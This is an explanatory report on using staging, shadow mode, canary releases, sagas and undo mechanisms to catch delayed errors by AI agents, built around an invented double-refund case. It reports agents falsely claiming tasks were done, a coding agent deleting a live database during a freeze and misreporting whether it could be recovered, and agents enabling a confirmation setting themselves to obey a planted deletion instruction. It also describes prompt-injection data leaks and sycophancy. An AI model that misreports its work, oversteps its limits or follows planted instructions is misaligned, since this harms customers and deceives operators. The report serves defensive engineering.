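# Catching delayed errors of AI agents with staging environments, shadow mode, canary releases and staged rollout

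## What a delayed error is and how release practices hold its effects back

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it read or change things outside itself, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment service. An agent's mistake can therefore have a direct effect, such as sending a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a bad answer that somebody may or may not act on. Some agent mistakes show at once, as a crash or an error message. A delayed error is a mistake that shows only hours or weeks after the agent makes it, by which time its effects may have spread.

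Software engineers have several ways to introduce a new system so that errors can show up before they do much damage. The main ones are staging environments, shadow mode, canary releases and staged rollout. These methods limit what an agent's errors can affect, but they don't make the errors less frequent.

### A refund paid twice

In an invented example, an online shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day. For each request, it looks up the order, decides whether the customer should get the money, pays, emails the customer and edits the customer record. One afternoon the payment service is slow. The agent sends a £40 refund and gets back a timeout, meaning only that no answer came in time. It sends the refund again, receives a confirmation, emails the customer and closes the request. But the first payment also went through, so the customer has received an extra £40. The log ends in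 a success, and the customer may not notice or mention the extra money. The shop finds out at the end of the month, when a bookkeeper matches refunds against orders.

The shop is invented, but agents have made the same kind of error in tests. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services, made them fail in various ways, and counted how often agents duplicated an action. The strongest models did so in 0.5% of episodes when the first request had gone through and they could look up the result. When the first request was still on its way as they checked, they found nothing and duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Li's simulated refund call was safe to repeat, so the duplicates were other actions, such as charges, posts and emails. The invented shop's payment service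 lacks that protection.

The caller can fix this particular fault directly by attaching an idempotency key to a request, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat and carry the request out only once. When every service in Li's sandbox accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Cautious release is for errors that nobody foresaw, since a shop that had foreseen the double refund would have fixed it with these keys.

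The same mistake happens in ordinary payment systems. *DRN-5985880*, a decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, describes how American Express credited a customer's annual cashback of £219.78 twice in April 2025. The customer said he knew nothing of it until August, when the company told him that it would take the money back in September. He complained about the sudden debit, and the ombudsman sided with the company. The time to show, meaning the time between an error and the first sign of it that a person or a check could notice, is hard to determine here, because a check of the company's books might have caught the second credit within days, while the customer learned of it after about four months. The September debit was a compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one that nobody can undo.

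Agents also commonly report actions they never completed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, including ones in which the agent told the customer a refund or booking change had gone through when the database had no record of it. These false reports made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. They made up only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, although Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause. Advani also tested AI judges that read the transcripts, but none scored above 0.65 on these conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges apparently took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A check at the moment of the error can therefore easily miss it, which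 is a large part of the case for delaying or limiting its effects.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant system. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, while automated checks, including more than 4,000 software tests, mostly reported no problems. In one incident, an error page got into the agent's source material, and the agent wrote a fluent news analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. Wu ran the system and selected the incidents because they were silent, so the figures give a sense of the range but provide little evidence of how common such failures are in other systems.

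Some errors stay hidden until a particular condition, called a trigger, occurs. In the double refund, the trigger is the timeout. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, had a storage fault in spring 2026 that appeared only in stale sessions, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. Anthropic's own staff did not catch it, but they were also using different builds from the public. An agent can handle thousands of cases correctly and still have a fault of this kind.

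### Four ways to release with care

A staging environment is a copy of the live system in which actions have no effect on real people, money or records. There, the shop's agent would pay refunds to invented customers from an empty account. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) includes a staging test in its checklist for organisations and advises testers to check the files the agent wrote, the database records it changed and the outside services it called, as well as its final answer. That advice suits the double refund, which is visible in the payment record but not in the final answer.

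Shadow mode, also called shadow testing among other names, means running a system on real inputs and recording its decisions without carrying them out. The shop's agent would receive all of today's requests and record what it would have paid, while the incumbent (the person, rule or older version whose decisions take effect) kept paying. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes sending the same traffic to the current and new versions and returning only the current version's responses to users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, a 2026 paper, recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, where it lets an organisation judge a language model's output without risk to patients.

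A canary release gives a new version a small share of real work for a limited time and compares it with the old version, which helps operators decide whether to continue the release (Google's *Canarying Releases*). The shop might send 500 of its 10,000 daily requests to the new agent and leave the other 9,500 with the old one as the control group. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because carbon monoxide affects the birds sooner than people, as Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine?* recounts. Customers in a canary release, however, will notice a delayed error such as a double refund no sooner than any other customers would.

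Staged rollout widens a release in steps, for example from 1% of requests to 5%, then 25%, then all, with a check before each step. The time a release stays at one stage before the next step is its soak time. Usage varies, and the widely read *Canary Release* (2014) applies the term "canary release" to the whole gradual process and gives "phased rollout" as a synonym. It helps to keep the terms apart, because a canary release is a trial to decide whether a release should go ahead, while a staged rollout is a way of getting it to everyone. The first step of a staged rollout is often a canary release.

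The answers to three questions separate the practices.

| Practice | Are the inputs real? | Do the actions take effect? | On how much of the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | Usually not: invented cases or copies of old ones | Only inside the copy | None of the live work |
| Shadow mode | Yes | No; the incumbent's decisions do | Any share up to all of it, for the record only |
| Canary release | Yes | Yes | A small share, for a limited time |
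| Staged rollout | Yes | Yes | A share that grows in steps, up to all of it |

Release practices also have a natural order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, puts offline tests and simulations first, then shadow mode alongside the existing controller, then a limited canary, and full deployment only after the operators have tested their monitoring and rollback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, likewise places the canary late in an agent's release, with preset conditions for returning work to the old version, such as a data-leak alert or an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

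Three related terms often come up in the same discussions. *Blue Green Deployment* describes keeping two production environments as alike as possible and switching all requests from one to the other, which makes rolling back quick but gives everyone the new version at the same time. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a feature flag as a switch that changes what a system does without changing its code. Engineers can use one to turn on a new version for a chosen share of users. An A/B test splits users between two variants to find out which does better, while a canary release is used to check for damage, though Google regards the two as effectively the same process.

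### New versions of the agent, and the work it produces

A company can release a new version of an agent in stages, and can also release the agent's work in stages. This report covers both.

A new version of an agent can use the same model as the old one. An agent consists of a model, a prompt (its standing written instructions), the tools it can call and its settings, and a change to any of these can alter what it does. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. It was one of three changes that degraded the product that spring. Each affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Some teams therefore treat prompts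 as carefully as program code. *AURA* (2026) describes a system of agents that diagnoses faults in recommendation software. Its engineers keep numbered versions of their prompts and re-evaluate them against past results before moving to a new model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises giving a changed prompt only 5–10% of traffic at first and watching it for 24 to 48 hours.

Work that an agent produces can be released in stages even when the agent itself hasn't changed. If the shop asks a programming agent to rewrite the rule that decides which returns qualify for a refund, it can try the new rule on 5% of requests, whoever or whatever wrote it. Configuration changes should be staged just as code changes are, since Google traces most of its own incidents to releases of one or the other. Changes to large numbers of records can also be staged. For example, an agent that has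 to correct 50,000 customer addresses can correct 500 and stop for a check. A single refund can't be tried on a small share of cases first, so any caution has to apply to the agent that pays it.

### Holding an effect back, or limiting whom it reaches

Staging environments and shadow mode hold an effect back entirely. If an agent in shadow mode decides to refund an order long past the return deadline, the system logs the decision without issuing the refund, and somebody can compare it with what the incumbent did. Canary releases and staged rollouts let the effect happen but limit how many people it reaches.

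Holding back all of the agent's actions hides some errors. In shadow mode the agent sends no payments, so no payment times out, the agent never retries, and the double refund never occurs, however long the trial lasts. A staging environment would produce the error only if somebody made the copied payment service time out, as Li did in the sandbox. Errors of judgement are visible in a log of the agent's decisions, but those that arise between the agent and the systems it acts on may appear only when it acts.

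The double refund would occur in a canary release, and it would involve real money. Suppose a new version of the agent pays twice on one request in 200. If it handles every request, it makes 50 double refunds a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. If it handles only 5% of requests, it makes 75 in the same month. Google makes the same calculation for a web service that fails on 20% of requests. If that service receives 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. The total damage falls in proportion to the share of traffic, but the error is just as bad for each customer it affects.

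In Google's example, a failed web request shows immediately, so the operators can withdraw the new version while its share of traffic is still small. The shop's log, however, records a success each time, and the 24 to 48 hours of monitoring that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests would end weeks before the bookkeeper could find the error. If the shop then moved everyone to the new version, the canary release would have done very little to limit the damage. The figure of 75 holds only if the share stays at 5% until someone finds the error.

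Someone also has to check for the kind of damage the release causes. OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. The update turned out to be sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release checked for sycophancy.

Once the shop discovers the double refunds, it can carry out a rollback, a return to the earlier version. *Canary Release* describes this as sending users back to the old software, which may be enough when a web page displayed wrongly. Here it prevents further double refunds but doesn't recover the 75 already paid. The shop can ask those customers for the money or write it off. If the agent had also emailed one customer's details to another, the shop couldn't undo the disclosure.

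## Sorting an agent's tasks by when their effects become final

Every action with an outside effect has a commit, the moment after which nobody can fully undo the effect. An email commits when it leaves the sender's mail server. An edit to a customer record may not commit for weeks, as long as the database keeps the old value and nobody has acted on the new one. Before choosing a release practice, an operator needs to know how much time passes between the agent's decision and the commit, and whether anyone could find an error in that time.

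### Two questions for each action

The operator can usually withhold an effect for some time after the agent has decided, but how long depends on the task. The shop can hold a refund until the evening without much complaint, whereas a customer in a live chat will wait perhaps ten seconds for a reply.

An error would show during the hold if a person or a check could find it by looking at the pending action alone, but not if the only evidence is what people do once the effect reaches them. Where no hold is possible, the question is whether a check would have found the error, given time to run.

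| | An error would show during a hold | An error would show only after the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can hold the effect | A code change that tests can check. Hold it and run the tests. | A price rule whose fault lies in how customers react. Try it on a few customers. |
| The operator can't hold the effect | A reply in a live chat. Check the agent's replies before it goes live. | A deletion without a backup, a market trade, a disclosure of private data. Forbid it, cap it or rebuild the tool. |

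A code change is the easy case. Suppose a programming agent rewrites the function that calculates return deadlines. The new code stays separate from the live software, so it affects nobody while a test checks whether it gives the right deadline for an order from 29 February. An hour's delay does almost no harm. But tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, which is how Wu's assistant could fail silently for weeks.

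A price rule can have a fault that appears only when shoppers see the price. Suppose the agent proposes raising the price of a £10 phone case by 8% at weekends. Tests can confirm that the rule produces £10.80, but they can't show whether shoppers will pay it. Holding the rule back for a year wouldn't help, because shoppers can't respond to a price they haven't seen. The shop can find out by showing the new price to a small share of shoppers, such as 2%, and comparing their purchases with everyone else's.

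That kind of small exposure makes sense only if the shop can bear or repair the harm to the few people affected. A shop can refund a shopper who overpaid by 80p, but showing 2% of patients' records to strangers is still a data breach. As with the double refund, the exposure also has to last long enough for the error to appear.

There is little time to check a live chat reply because the customer is waiting. A supervisor would quickly spot a wrong returns deadline in the draft, but only an automatic check that takes a second or two fits into the conversation. Slower checks have to happen before the agent goes live, on drafts that are never sent. In shadow mode, human staff answer the customers, and the supervisor can read the agent's drafts the next morning.

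Deletions, trades and disclosures can all become final before anyone notices a mistake, but for different reasons. A mistaken deletion looks like any other until somebody needs the file. Deletions are the easiest of the three to make reversible, since the operator can restore files from a backup. Delaying a trade by an hour changes its price, and whether it was a bad bet depends on later prices. A disclosure can be stopped only before the data leaves, and its log entry looks like ordinary correspondence.

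The sorting applies to errors as much as to actions. If a client asks for 1,000 shares and the agent orders 10,000, comparing the order with the request will reveal the mistake, but the same comparison won't catch a foolish trade of the right size. An operator who sorts only by action will put "make a payment" in one category and overlook the payment errors that belong in another.

### The refund agent, action by action

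Sorted this way, the refund agent's work looks less uniform than a list of its tools would suggest.

| Action | How long the shop can hold it | Errors that show during the hold | Errors that show only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order in the shop's own database | No need, since nothing changes | The wrong customer's order | None from the lookup itself |
| Query an outside service, such as a courier's tracking site | A second or two, because the agent needs the answer | Personal details that don't belong in the query | Misuse of those details by whoever received them |
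| Decide on the refund | Until payment | A refund past the deadline or above the price paid | A dishonest claim that looks honest |
| Pay | Until the evening, perhaps a few days | A wrong amount, or two instructions for one order | A duplicate that arises as the money goes out |
| Email the customer | Minutes to hours | A wrong name, address or amount | Wording that customers misunderstand |
| Edit the customer record | As long as the database keeps the old value | An impossible date or a missing field | A plausible but false note that a colleague relies on |

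The payment row applies to the double refund. Suppose that instead of paying directly, the agent adds an instruction to a queue, which the shop releases at 6 p.m. A timeout at the queue could still lead the agent to enter the same refund twice, but both instructions would stay in the queue for hours, where a search for repeated order numbers would find them. If the timeout comes later, when the queue's own program sends the money, the hold is over and only an idempotency key helps.

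An email sent at noon to confirm a refund becomes false if the shop cancels the refund at six, so the two actions should be held together and the email sent last. *Cordon* (2026) describes a general version of this approach for agents that use tools. The system records external effects without releasing them and checks the task as a whole. It then either releases the effects or blocks them and reverses the local changes.

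Holding back an edit to the customer record in that way would be a mistake, because colleagues would keep working from the old record and nobody could notice a false note. It's better to let the edit appear, save the previous value, and rely on the people who read the record to find any errors.

Reading from the shop's own database is mostly harmless, but a query to an outside service is final as soon as the agent sends it. If an agent pastes a customer's name and complaint into a public search engine, the search company has both, and no later step can take them back. An attacker can extract data the same way by planting an instruction that makes the agent open a web address with private data written into it.

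*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a rule for catching data leaks on recordings of earlier agent runs. Once an agent has read any data, the rule treats every later call that could send data outside as irreversible and asks for approval, even if the call only fetches a web page, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have paused all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule that asked for approval only before writes would have paused 18, missing the other 11 because it didn't treat web reads as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule made 1,895 approval requests, and the stricter rule made nine more. That is a good trade, although the 29 attacks are a selected group from runs of a single older model, and a replay can't establish whether a person would have refused the requests.

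### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where one task may involve dozens of small edits to a file, and sampling by call gives such tasks extra weight. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call without seeing the full session, and Anthropic couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests.

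An average like this can be far off for a particular agent. The shop's agent makes at least four calls for each refund it grants. Nobody can recall the email, and the shop can recover the payment only by asking for it back, so on a strict count half of those calls are irreversible. Even at the average rate of 0.8%, a task of 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of including an irreversible call if such calls were spread evenly across all work (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). They probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would make the real share of 50-call tasks that include one lower.

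Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls. They labelled 536 tools on a five-class scale. The tools were available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other programs.

| Class | What it means | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 62.1% |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 5.8% |
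| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 21.5% |

More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore irreversible. The labels are drafts, however, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them. Of the other 73, 67 were stricter. If anything, this suggests that the 21.5% figure is too low, though a review by one of the two authors is a weak check. The figure is also compatible with Anthropic's, since an agent may have access to a dangerous tool but call harmless ones nearly all the time.

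That habit may be changing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimated the use of 177,436 MCP tools from download numbers. Tools that act on the world, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them support moderately important work such as editing files, but financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. Researchers building agents to run live computer services have been more cautious. Of the 22 systems reviewed in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), only two could change anything, both within tight limits.

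### Making an action holdable

Many actions commit immediately only because of their tools' design. A different tool can add a delay between the decision and the commit.

For email, the simplest change is to let the agent write drafts but let only a person or a separate program send them. If nobody has time to read 10,000 drafts a day, the shop can delay sending instead, though this protects less well. If the emails go out evenly around the clock, a 30-minute delay keeps about 200 in the outbox at any moment. An alarm can still stop those 200, but not the ones that left earlier. The delay therefore suits errors that set off an alarm quickly, such as sending everyone the same message.

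With soft deletion, the database marks a record as deleted and hides it immediately, but erases it only after a set period, often 30 days. A colleague who misses the record can report the problem while the shop can still restore it, whereas the recipient of an unsent email can't report a mistake they haven't seen. This makes soft deletion unusually good at catching delayed errors. It fails when nobody looks for the record until the period has ended, as may happen with papers for an annual tax return, and it can't satisfy a customer with a legal right to have their data erased.

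A database branch is a separate version of the data that the agent can change while everyone else keeps using the original. A reviewer inspects the branch, then merges or discards it. For the 50,000 customer addresses mentioned earlier, the reviewer can check the complete result before any parcel goes to a new address. But the live data keeps changing, so the merge has to account for customers who moved while the branch was waiting.

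Card payments have a built-in hold. A hotel or shop can first ask the customer's bank to authorise an amount, which reserves the money, and then capture (take) it later. If an agent makes a mistaken charge, the seller can cancel it before capture and no money is taken, although the customer has less to spend in the meantime. This hold doesn't cover refunds, which send money to the customer, so the invented shop needs its own queue for them.

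Changes to a database's structure should be made more slowly. Suppose a programming agent wants to replace a single address field with separate fields for street and postcode. If it deletes the old field on the same day, going back to the old software won't help, because that software needs the deleted field. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, recommends adding the new structure before removing the old and keeping both working long enough to allow a reversal. In practice, the software writes every new address to both places for a while, then starts reading from the new fields. These steps are easy to reverse, and the old field is deleted only after some weeks without trouble.

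When a system holds an action, it also has to return something to the agent, which may otherwise conclude that the action failed and try again. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives an acknowledgement that its email is in a queue, and the system sends the email only when the larger task is ready to commit. This is enough when the next step doesn't depend on the recipient, but if the agent needs a reply before it can continue, the hold stops the task.

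### Deleted databases and unenforced holds

Stein notes that agents have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The investor Jason Lemkin described the best-known deletion in July 2025. Replit's programming agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that a rollback couldn't recover the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

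The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, so the agent could delete the data as soon as it decided to. If its tool had only been able to mark data for deletion, a one-hour delay before permanent deletion would have been long enough, because people notice a missing live database within minutes. The agent's false report about recovery is a reason to test the undo beforehand rather than rely on what the agent says. A delay would have helped less with the patient records, because it would have had to come before the exposure, and someone would have had to recognise during it that the data was private.

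Most deletion tools have no enforced pause before they run. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated, from a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, that 90% of the registry's destructive tools don't ask for confirmation themselves. The program through which a person uses the agent could ask instead, but 32 of the 41 open-source programs and toolkits studied have no approval step by default. One database server asks the user before deleting a whole database, but deletes it without asking if the connected program can't pass on the question.

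Some tools won't delete anything unless a "confirm" setting is on, but this setting doesn't work as a hold if the agent can switch it on by itself. Yao and colleagues gave agents a list of notes that contained a planted instruction to delete one called "tax records 2025". In one version of the test, the planted text didn't mention the setting, but the deletion still went through in 127 of 169 attempts because the models found the setting in the tool's description or refusal message and switched it on. These were low-cost models, and one of the five never attempted the deletion.

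Of the pairings of a destructive tool with one of 25 applications, 60.7% run without approval. Asking a person before every tool call that isn't marked as safe would cut that share to 5.4%. But among tools that had looked risky and turned out not to be destructive, it would raise the share of pairings in which the user is asked from 32.5% to 82.6%, and somebody who approves harmless requests all day may stop reading them. Approval also relies only on a person reading the request. That is enough to stop the deletion of a live database, but it is of little use against a plausible refund to a dishonest customer.

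### Compensation and the saga

When an effect has already committed, what remains is compensation. The standard account comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were looking for a way to run jobs that take hours or days without locking everybody else out of the data. Their answer was to split a long job, which they called a saga, into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that commit one by one. For each step except the last, the programmer also writes a compensating step, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ₋₁. The database system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step runs, or the job stops after some step j and the system works backwards:

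T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating step makes up for the effects of an earlier step, but it doesn't necessarily restore the state that existed before it. For example, if a saga reserves an airline seat and then has to give it up, it can't reset the number of reservations to its earlier value, because other people may have booked in the meantime. It has to subtract one from the current number.

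The last step of a saga needs no compensation, because the saga is complete once that step succeeds. This suggests that an agent should take its irreversible action last. The refund agent should mark the order as refunded, issue the payment, and then send the email. If the payment fails, the agent can remove the mark, and the customer never hears about a refund that didn't happen. This order works for only one irreversible action per task. If a task has two, the first may succeed and the second fail, and Mohammadi and colleagues concede that their software can't prevent this unless the outside services cooperate.

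Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge that a step that fires a missile may have no compensating step. They propose compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. Other users can see a saga's intermediate results before it finishes, and may act on them. If a compensating step contains a fault, running it again will probably fail in the same way, so they suggest either using a second version written differently or having a programmer repair the step by hand. They call the manual repair inelegant but practical.

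*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and ways of failing. The shop's agent, for example, may be allowed to pay customers but not to take money from them. When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's work may also require coordination with the others, a problem that *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) leaves open. If a second agent has seen the refund in the record and sent an apology voucher, the customer still has the voucher after the shop recovers the refund.

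Sagas miss delayed errors because they compensate only when a job fails partway. In the double refund, every step reports success, so no compensating step runs. When the bookkeeper finds the extra £40, somebody has to start the compensation by hand and work out what else followed from the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that an operator who later discovers a bad record can list the effects that need compensation. Few systems are close to doing this. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

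### Undo systems for agents, and how they fare in tests

Recent systems for agents mostly adapt these older ideas. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems, SagaLLM (2025) and STRATUS (2026). SagaLLM generates compensating steps when it plans a job and runs them in reverse if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them depending on a measure of severity. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool saves whatever a reversal would need before it acts, such as a full copy of a database it is about to delete. Tools that send outside mail or make payments have no reversal, so the system does not run them until all the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work.

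Mohammadi and colleagues directly compared holding with compensating. They set up 500 cases in which an agent tried to send an email and then something went wrong, such as a failed tool or a timeout, that meant the email should not have been sent. Without any protection, all 500 emails went out. Saga-style compensation let 400 out, since it can only act after the event. Holding the emails until the task committed let none out. It also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases. However, every invalid case included a signal that the task should stop. The system has a place to attach a check on whether an email is correct, but it doesn't judge this itself, so an email with a wrong amount and no other sign of trouble would still be sent when the task committed.

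Undoing a change can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi let a program edit a file, had a simulated colleague add to another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In all four test files, this erased the colleague's work along with the program's edit. Merging the versions removed only the program's edit, and when the program and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. The same problem occurred in databases, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The later an error appears, the more work other people have added in the meantime, so restoring a saved copy that would have worked well after five minutes may work poorly after a month.

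Actions that stop halfway are harder still. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents at different moments in simulated business tasks. When a service had carried out a request but its confirmation was lost, as in the double refund, plain retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials with two small open models. Two commercial models did no better overall, at 51% and 66%. Checking for duplicates on every service raised the commercial models' recovery rate from 33% to 97%, consistent with Li's findings on idempotency keys. But in four tasks where the fault occurred partway through a change, retrying recovered none of the runs, with or without such keys. Checking the current state before retrying recovered 26%, all in one task where the agent could see what was already in place and had a way to finish.

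All of these systems depend on someone classifying the actions correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, so that the system no longer treated sending as irreversible, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Waghmare and Sufi guard against omissions by treating every unclassified tool as irreversible until someone shows otherwise. That default leads to some unnecessary approvals, and it doesn't protect against misclassified tools.

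## Trying the agent in a staging environment

An operator can safely find a mislabelled tool in a staging environment, because any email that the system should have held goes to a test outbox and is never delivered. Operators can find many other faults the same way, as long as the staging environment behaves enough like the live system. Building such an environment is more work for an agent than for ordinary software, because an agent may call its tools in almost any order, and a missing or half-finished tool changes what it does next.

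### Building the copy

The shop first needs data, which it can copy from its live records or make up. Copied records include unusual cases that occur in real trade, such as a customer with two accounts or an order paid partly by gift card. They also contain real people's details, so the shop has to replace names, addresses and card numbers before using them. It should use the same false name for a customer everywhere, or the agent will find orders that match no customer. Invented records avoid the privacy problem but include only the unusual cases that somebody thought of. In either case, no email address in the test data should be able to reach a person, and internet authorities have set aside domains such as example.com for this purpose.

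Each tool that changes something then needs a stand-in, a program that accepts the same calls as the real service but acts only inside the copy. The stand-in must keep state, so that if the agent pays £40 and then looks up the payment history, the £40 is there. A stand-in that only answered "success" to every call would hide the double refund, because there would be no payment history to show the second payment. The stand-in must also be able to fail on request. To reproduce the double refund, it records the payment but sends no reply. Li's results suggest adding a harder setting, in which the payment goes through only after the agent has checked for it.

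Letting a language model improvise the services' replies is quicker. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reconstruct an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An improvised service can respond to calls that nobody planned for, but it may lose track of a payment made forty steps earlier, and the model under test may notice that the service is simulated. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of their results because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the findings. For anything involving money, an ordinary program with a small database is probably a better stand-in.

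The agent also needs its own credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to access services. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists narrowly limited credentials among the basic parts of an agent system. If the agent has only a staging key and calls the real payment service by mistake, the service rejects the key and the call fails. But settings files and old support notes copied into staging sometimes contain live keys, which could let such a call succeed. The shop should search the copied data for live keys before the agent gets access to it.

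The next barrier is a network block on every outgoing connection except those to the stand-ins. The block has to be outside the agent, so that the agent can't change it. Before each run, a short script can test the block by trying to open an outside website and send an email. If either attempt works, the run shouldn't start.

The shop can then replay past cases. For example, it might pick 200 requests from the last quarter that ended in a refund and restore each order to its state on the day the customer wrote. Otherwise the agent would see that the refund had already been paid and decline the request. After each run, a program checks the final records for one payment of the right amount and one matching email. Each case needs several runs because the agent can handle the same request differently each time. Replay works well when the customer writes only once. In a longer exchange, the customer's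 recorded second message answers a question from an employee, so if the agent asks something else, the shop needs a simulated customer.

### Moving the clock forward

The shop would still have to wait for the bookkeeper's month-end checks. It can have them happen the same afternoon by giving the staging environment its own clock and moving that clock forward.

Suppose that in the live system one in 200 payments times out after the money has been sent, and the agent then pays again. This produces the 50 double refunds a day in the earlier example. A staging run of 200 refunds would have a 37% chance of including no such timeout (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the shop sets the payment stand-in to time out on 20 of the 200 refunds. To keep the sums simple, every refund is £40.

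| Staging clock | What happens | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 2 p.m. | The agent handles 200 requests and pays again after each of the 20 timeouts | 200 closed requests, each logged as a success |
| 13 to 29 June | The nightly jobs run, one day after another | Nothing unusual |
| 30 June | The month-end check matches refunds against orders | 220 payments for 200 orders, £800 too much |

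In staging, the 18 days take a few minutes. If a person normally does the matching, the bookkeeper can do it on the staging accounts, or a short program can apply the same rule. Once that program exists, the shop has little reason to wait until the end of the month to run it. Running it every night on the live accounts would cut the time an error takes to appear from weeks to a day.

Every part of the copy has to use the same clock. If the agent's prompt still gives the date as 12 June after the order database has moved to the 30th, the agent will accept returns whose deadline has passed, and the shop will record a fault that the live system doesn't have. Moving the clock forward a day at a time is safer than jumping ahead, because nightly jobs that depend on one another then run in order. Moving the clock also makes login sessions and security certificates expire, which can stop a run for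 reasons unrelated to the agent. Some of those interruptions are still worth investigating, because Claude Code's storage fault appeared only in stale sessions.

Advancing the staging clock triggers only scheduled events. It doesn't make a customer notice an extra £40 or lead a colleague to rely on a false note. The shop can script such events, for instance by having a simulated customer write on day ten to ask about a second payment, but only for errors somebody has already thought of.

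### What the copy leaves out

If nobody had set the stand-in to time out, the clock could run to December and the books would still balance.

Artificial traffic is a poor source of such conditions because, as Google notes, it exercises a program's code well but covers the system's possible states badly. In the shop, one such state might be a half-finished refund on an order the customer has since changed. Performance faults also typically appear only under heavy load. A payment service is often slow because it is busy, so a quiet staging environment is unlikely to produce the timeout by itself.

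Adding load can be dangerous if any part of the copy still connects to a real service. In Google's example, artificial load on a billing system might trigger calls to card providers, which would then charge real customers. Testers can leave out the dangerous parts, but those parts then go untested. The refund agent's most dangerous step is the payment, which is also where the double refund arises, so the shop has to include that step and rely on the stand-in being accurate.

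Stand-ins are often too permissive. The real payment service may refuse a refund to a card the customer has since cancelled, while the stand-in accepts it. The agent then first encounters a refusal in live work and may respond by paying another way, such as with a voucher. Many payment companies offer their own test service. The shop can send the same few hundred calls to that service and to its stand-in, then investigate every difference. The shop can also collect refusals from its live logs and program the stand-in to repeat them.

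Simulated customers are usually language models given a short description of a person and a problem, and they can be easier to deal with than real ones. They have the order number ready and answer the question they are asked, while real customers attach a photograph of the wrong item or come back two days later wanting an exchange instead. The errors that appear may also depend on what the simulated customer can do. Advani's simulated agents made far fewer false reports of success in tasks where the customer could check the result. The shop could base some simulated customers on its worst real conversations, let them check a bank balance, and have a few lie.

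Even a carefully built staging environment lacks the conditions that nobody thought to include. Real requests bring in some of them, which is one reason to follow staging with shadow mode.

### When a test reaches real systems

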